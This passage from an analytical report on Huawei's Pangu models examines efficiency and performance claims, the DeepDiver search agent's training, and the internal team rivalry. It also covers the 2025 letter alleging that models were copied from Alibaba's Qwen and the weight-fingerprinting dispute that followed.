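The model used about 8.4 times fewer tokens on GSM8K, which is probably the source of the eightfold claim, but only 11 percent fewer on MATH500. Equal numbers of both kinds of problem would still require a little over half the original tokens. Huawei therefore overstated the gain in "overall model inference efficiency", unless it had separate results for the larger model.

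Choosing the wrong mode can also reduce accuracy. When the team forced the model to answer AIME problems in fast mode, its score dropped from 81.9 to 35.8.

### How DeepDiver searches the web

DeepDiver is a research agent that looks things up over several steps before it answers. *Pangu DeepDiver* (Shi, Tan et al., 2025) describes a loop in which the model reasons about what it knows, then either queries a search engine or answers. If it searches, it reads the results and starts the loop again.

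The researchers built WebPuzzle, a set of about 24,000 training questions that usually require searching. In one riddle, the model must name a Chinese social media app that US users joined as "refugees" because of a government ban and whose parent company is based in Shanghai. The model might find candidates with one search and check the headquarters with another before answering Xiaohongshu, also known as RedNote.

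Training began with examples written by DeepSeek-R1. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries each question several times and training makes the better attempts more likely. They calculated how much better an attempt was with this formula:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and the mean and standard deviation cover all attempts at that question. If one of four attempts earns 1 and the others earn 0, the successful attempt gets a value of 1.73 and the others get −0.58.

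Shi and colleagues added a bonus of 1 for a successful attempt that used the search engine when every attempt without it had failed. The bonus often makes no difference because their formula divides by the spread of the rewards, so rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 2 give exactly the same values as 0, 0, 0 and 1. The bonus matters only if the attempts also differ in some other reward, such as the one for following the required format.

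The change in grading had a clearer effect. At first a lenient grader rewarded partly correct answers, which kept training stable. After 80 steps progress stalled, and the researchers switched to a strict grader that checked each answer three times and required two approvals. In a version of DeepDiver built on Alibaba's Qwen model, the switch raised accuracy on WebPuzzle from 29.1 to 37.6 percent, while staying with the lenient grader brought almost no improvement.

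The version built on Huawei's own 7-billion-parameter model scored 38.1 percent, up from 20.4 before the training. DeepSeek-R1, with the same search tools and nearly 100 times as many parameters, scored 37.1. That gap is about three questions on the 275-question test, which Huawei wrote. DeepSeek-R1 did better on the other three tests, by 1 to 14 points. Shi and colleagues attribute this mostly to the small model's more limited stored knowledge.

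At the conference, Huawei said DeepDiver could take no more than five minutes to answer a question that required over ten steps, and could write reports of more than 10,000 words. In the paper's tests, the Pangu version averaged about three search rounds per question. Each round could include up to five queries, so Huawei may have counted queries as steps.

### A blast furnace in numbers

Huawei's most concrete example for Pangu 5.5 came from China Baowu, a steel company. A blast furnace reacts slowly, so operators who cannot predict its temperature tend to burn extra fuel to keep the iron from getting too cold. Huawei said that with Pangu's predictions, more than 90 percent of the molten iron came out within the target temperature range. Baowu saved 2 kilograms of fuel per ton of iron, or 20 tons of fuel per furnace per day.

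These figures imply a furnace that makes 10,000 tons of iron a day, which is realistic for a large one. Over a year, the saving would be 7,300 tons of fuel, worth about $1.8 million per furnace at an assumed price of $250 a ton. But a large furnace burns roughly 500 kilograms of fuel per ton of iron, so the saving is only about 0.4 percent, and better coke or ore could easily have the same effect. Crediting the saving to Pangu would require comparing similar furnaces with and without it, or at least knowing how the furnace performed before.

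Huawei's totals are harder to interpret. It said customers had used Pangu in more than 500 "scenarios" across over 30 industries, up from 400 scenarios a year earlier. In July 2023 it had credited the mining model alone with more than 1,000 "sub-scenarios", and three days later it cited "over 300 core scenarios" in coal mining. The company was evidently counting different things, and none of these numbers measures how many people used Pangu or how often.

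### The open release of 30 June 2025

Ten days after the 5.5 launch, Huawei announced that it would let anyone download two Pangu models, a dense one with 7 billion parameters and the 72-billion-parameter Pangu Pro MoE. It also open-sourced software for running models efficiently on Ascend chips. The larger model's weights were available immediately on GitCode, a Chinese code-sharing site, and the smaller model's were to follow, according to The Decoder's *Huawei is open sourcing AI models from its Pangu series*. The release did not include the new 718-billion-parameter model.

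Baidu had just open-sourced its Ernie 4.5 models, and DeepSeek and Alibaba already offered strong models for free. Huawei had another reason to release Pangu openly, because developers who adopted it would have an incentive to use Huawei's chips. The release also let outsiders test Huawei's claims and examine the weights.

### Aims since 2025

At the June 2026 conference, Richard Yu presented openPangu 2.0 in two sizes, with 505 billion and 92 billion parameters. Yu, who had taken charge of Pangu the previous autumn, called Huawei a global pioneer of large models but admitted that it had since not done Pangu well, "for various reasons", and that this should not have happened. Huawei now aimed to be first in China and later in the world. Yu said Huawei was concentrating on speed rather than size because chips were in short supply. IT之家 reported from the launch that Huawei claimed up to twice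 the output per chip of other leading open models. 智东西's *5050亿参数！余承东开源盘古新模型，"世界第一"还有些距离* (2026) reported that Huawei's technical report on the new models did not compare them with other companies' models, and judged that Huawei was still some way from first place.

Huawei Cloud stopped selling both 2.0 models on 6 November 2026, introduced openPangu-2.1-Pro on 15 November and shut down the older services on 30 November, according to IT之家's *2.1-Pro 接棒* (2026). The nine-day gap before the new model's introduction may explain the rumours that Huawei Cloud had given up selling Pangu. Huawei said the new model was better at online research, operating HarmonyOS devices, writing HarmonyOS apps and generating low-level code for Ascend chips. It also planned to build the model into its own tools for programming, office work and creating software agents. In 2023 Huawei had promised to reshape mines,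 railways and banks, but most of these improvements help people who build software for Huawei's own operating system and chips.

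## How the work was divided inside Huawei

Huawei Cloud put its name on the Pangu products, but other parts of the company built most of the language models behind them. The best evidence of who did what is the author lists and acknowledgements in the research papers. A letter from a self-described employee gives a fuller and much angrier account, most of which is hard to check.

### Who signed the papers

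| Model | People named | Organisations credited | Training chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α (2021) | 38 | Noah's Ark Lab, Central Software Institute, Peng Cheng Laboratory, Peking University | Ascend |
| Pangu-Weather (2022) | 6 | Huawei Cloud | Nvidia |
| PanGu-Σ (2023) | 17 | Noah's Ark Lab, Distributed and Parallel Software Lab | Ascend |
| Pangu Ultra (2025) | 52 | Huawei, without departments | Ascend |

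Zeng and colleagues did not state where each of PanGu-α's 38 authors worked, and only thanked the four organisations at the end of the paper. Accounts of who led the project differ. Noah's Ark Lab listed itself first and Peng Cheng Laboratory third in its announcement, which the MindSpore developers reposted. *PanguAlpha*, the model's page in the MindFormers library of MindSpore models, uses nearly the same sentence but describes a team led by Peng Cheng. Both laboratories had a reasonable claim to have led the project, since Peng Cheng owned the computing cluster and hosted the code, and several of the language researchers came from Noah's Ark.

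PanGu-Σ lists no outside partners. Of its 17 authors, 14 worked at Noah's Ark Lab and three at Huawei's Distributed and Parallel Software Lab. Six were also authors on the PanGu-α paper. The listed affiliations show that at least two of PanGu-α's four joint first authors, Xiaozhe Ren and Teng Su, were working for Huawei by 2023. The paper doesn't explain the partners' absence, but Huawei may have needed less help because PanGu-Σ ran on far fewer chips than PanGu-α.

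Pangu-Weather came from a different group. *Research on the Spatial Data Intelligent Foundation Model* (2024) attributes it to researchers at Huawei Cloud, and none of Pangu-Weather's six authors is listed on the papers on PanGu-α, PanGu-Σ or Pangu Ultra. According to *Pangu-Weather* (2022), the team trained each forecasting model in about 15 days on a Huawei Cloud cluster of 192 Nvidia V100 processors. The best-known Pangu model therefore doesn't show that Ascend chips can train large models.

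*Pangu Ultra* (2025) lists 17 core contributors and 35 others. None of them signed the PanGu-α paper, and only one, Jiansheng Wei, signed the PanGu-Σ paper. But two of the core contributors, Wenyong Huang and Yasheng Wang, had worked with Ren and other future PanGu-α authors on NEZHA, a Chinese language model from 2019.

The last name on a paper often belongs to the head of the group. In 2023, Jun Yao was listed last. In 2025, Wang Yunhe was listed last among the core contributors to Pangu Ultra, and last again in *Pangu Pro MoE*.

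### One language model or two in April 2021?

Huawei Cloud reportedly worked with Recurrent AI, a Chinese start-up, on the language model it launched a day before PanGu-α. Based on the documents, this appears to have been a different model from PanGu-α, but the evidence is not conclusive.

The two models differed in size and in the partners credited. In its announcement of PanGu-α, Noah's Ark Lab credits neither Huawei Cloud nor Recurrent AI with building the model. It refers to Huawei Cloud only by listing ModelArts, Huawei Cloud's service for AI developers, among the technology used.

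The test results are better evidence. At the launch, Huawei Cloud reported that its model ranked first on the CLUE tests. A day later, the PanGu-α team wrote that it was still evaluating its largest model. The 13-billion-parameter version had scored about 46 percent on OCNLI, a CLUE task with three possible answers, where guessing would give 33 percent.

However, the PanGu-α team had not fine-tuned its model for that task, and fine-tuning can raise such scores substantially. Huawei Cloud may have entered a smaller, fine-tuned model related to PanGu-α. The two models may also have shared data or code.

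### The letter of July 2025

On 4 July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of basing Pangu Pro MoE on an Alibaba model. Soon afterwards, someone who claimed to work on Pangu at Noah's Ark Lab posted a long letter on GitHub. A copy, *盘古之殇* (2025), or "The Sorrow of Pangu", appeared on a Chinese web-hosting forum on 6 July. The writer admitted some of the account came from colleagues, and offered no internal records for fear of being traced by Huawei.

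The letter describes an organisation run like a military campaign. The Pangu teams belonged to the "Fourth Field", apparently named after a Communist army in China's civil war, and were divided into numbered "columns". The fourth column built the base language models. The sixteenth was the "small-model lab" of Wang Yunhe, who directed all of Noah's Ark by the time of the letter. Huawei called staff from other cities to Suzhou, where they received "mission orders" with deadlines and worked on Saturdays. They stayed in hotels for at least a week, and some could not go home for a month or two.

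The writer had heard that Noah's Ark was a research laboratory but found that the Pangu staff had become suppliers of models for the Xiaoyi assistant, Huawei Cloud and the company's network equipment business. This fits Huawei's public announcements that Huawei Cloud sold Pangu and that Xiaoyi had used it since 2023. The staff's days were full of meetings, reviews and progress reports, and they often had to apply for permission to run experiments.

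Much of the letter concerns the rivalry between the fourth column and Wang's lab. One dispute was over the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. The base-model team's early tokenizer used a whole token for every digit, space and Chinese character, which wasted computing power. Jun Yao, then director of Noah's Ark, decided that two large models should switch to a vocabulary that drew on one from Wang's lab. The switch failed on the 71-billion-parameter model. On the 135-billion-parameter model, it took at least a trillion tokens of further training and brought no improvement. The two teams later tested newer tokenizers against each other. Neither was clearly better, and managers chose the one from Wang's lab.

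The writer also complained that the rules were applied unequally. The base-model team had to document each model version and which model it came from, while Wang's lab allegedly ignored these procedures and took the other team's data and code. The fourth column called Wang's lab the "mouse-clicking lab".

The most serious allegation is that Wang's lab repeatedly took other companies' models, trained them further and presented them as Huawei's own. The table compares the letter's history of the models with what Huawei published.

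| Model | Team | Origin according to the letter | What Huawei published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38B MoE and 71B dense (2023) | Base-model team | The 38B model came from the 13-billion-parameter PanGu-α | Pangu 3.0 came in sizes that included 38 and 71 billion |
| First 135B | Base-model team | Enlarged from the 71B model; 107 layers | Pangu 5.0 included a 135-billion size |
| Second 135B | Small-model lab | Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 110B, trained further; 82 layers | No separate model |
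| Third 135B, Pangu Ultra | Base-model team | Trained from scratch | A 94-layer model trained on 13.2 trillion tokens |
| 72B MoE, Pangu Pro MoE | Small-model lab | Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B, trained further | A model trained on 13 trillion tokens; Huawei denies copying |
| 718B MoE | Two rival efforts | One from DeepSeek-V3, one from scratch | One model, Pangu Ultra MoE |

According to the letter, the second 135B model went to other Huawei departments and to outside customers with code that still used the Qwen name. Colleagues wanted to report this internally, but managers reportedly stopped them. The letter does not make clear which of the two 718-billion-parameter models *Pangu Ultra MoE* describes.

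Other sources confirm some of the letter, but mostly the parts that were already public. Wang did run Noah's Ark, and Yao's place on the PanGu-Σ paper is consistent with the letter's claim that he ran it earlier. Two of the laboratory heads named in the letter, Tang Ruiming and Liu Wulong, contributed to Pangu Ultra. The model sizes also match Huawei's announcements. These details suggest that the writer knew the program well, but an outsider could have collected them. The letter is the only source for the account of how the second 135B model was made.

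The letter says that a 230-billion-parameter dense model, trained from scratch, failed, yet Huawei offered a 230-billion-parameter size with Pangu 5.0 in June 2024. A later attempt may have succeeded, or Huawei may have built that model another way. The writer may also have been wrong, or Huawei may have advertised a model it didn't have.

The letter's writer defends Huawei on Pangu Ultra, insisting that the team did train it from scratch and without loss spikes. The writer also says that the team went back to an earlier point and restarted several times when the training signals looked abnormal. The smooth run may therefore be partly due to close monitoring, and not only to the scaling method in the paper.

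The writer was also on the losing side of the rivalry and probably gave Wang's lab too little credit. The letter says the lab had no part in the hard work behind the third generation of models, but it also says Pangu Ultra used the lab's tokenizer.

### The dispute over Pangu Pro MoE

HonestAGI based its case on a simple measurement in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), which calculated how widely the parameters varied in four kinds of attention matrix, layer by layer, and compared the resulting curves between models. The four correlations between Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen 2.5 14B averaged 0.927, while most pairs of models fell between 0.3 and 0.7. Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July that its model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*.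 It acknowledged using open-source code from other models, which would explain the Alibaba copyright notice that *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model After Allegations of Copying Alibaba's* (zhangxinyue, 2025) mentions among the evidence. Reusing code is common and does not show that Huawei reused the trained parameters. In a later outside test, *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) found that HonestAGI's method was 99.6 percent accurate on LeaFBench, a collection of 149 models. This high accuracy doesn't settle the dispute, because all 149 come from seven base models, according to *Reading Between the Lines* (2025). The collection therefore contains at most 21 pairs of independently trained base models, which gives little idea of how often such models look alike by chance. Zhang and Goldstein also note that it lacks models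 enlarged from smaller ones, and HonestAGI alleged that Pangu Pro MoE was made this way. They list Pangu Pro MoE as a model of "unclear origin".

### Changes of control

Huawei Cloud reportedly reorganised in 2025, though it is unclear how this affected its Pangu staff. There is better evidence that Huawei put Richard Yu, the head of its device business, in charge of Pangu that autumn. The title of DIGITIMES's *Huawei's PanguLM comeback hinges on Richard Yu after credibility hit* (2026) suggests that part of his job was to repair the models' reputation. DIGITIMES had reported on 30 September 2025 that Yu would also lead Huawei's Investment Review Board, which probably gave him more influence over spending as well as the models.

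The appointment let the chairman of the device business, a major customer for the models, set priorities for the researchers who built them. In the letter, the device business was one of several departments that pressed the researchers for models. The appointment may help explain why Pangu's 2026 updates concentrated on HarmonyOS. When Yu launched HarmonyOS 7 in June 2026, however, he did not reveal which large model it used, as 黄 pointed out.

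Wang Yunhe reportedly left Huawei in March 2026. On 30 March DIGITIMES reported that the company's "PanguLM lead" had left, though its headline gave no name, and said that the exit had revived the controversy over the models. It is unclear whether the departure was related to the accusations.

If the letter is right, Huawei had already lost other researchers. The writer said former colleagues had joined companies including ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Tencent and Kuaishou, and blamed Huawei for not knowing how to keep talented people. At the June 2026 conference, Yu publicly invited AI specialists to join the Pangu team.
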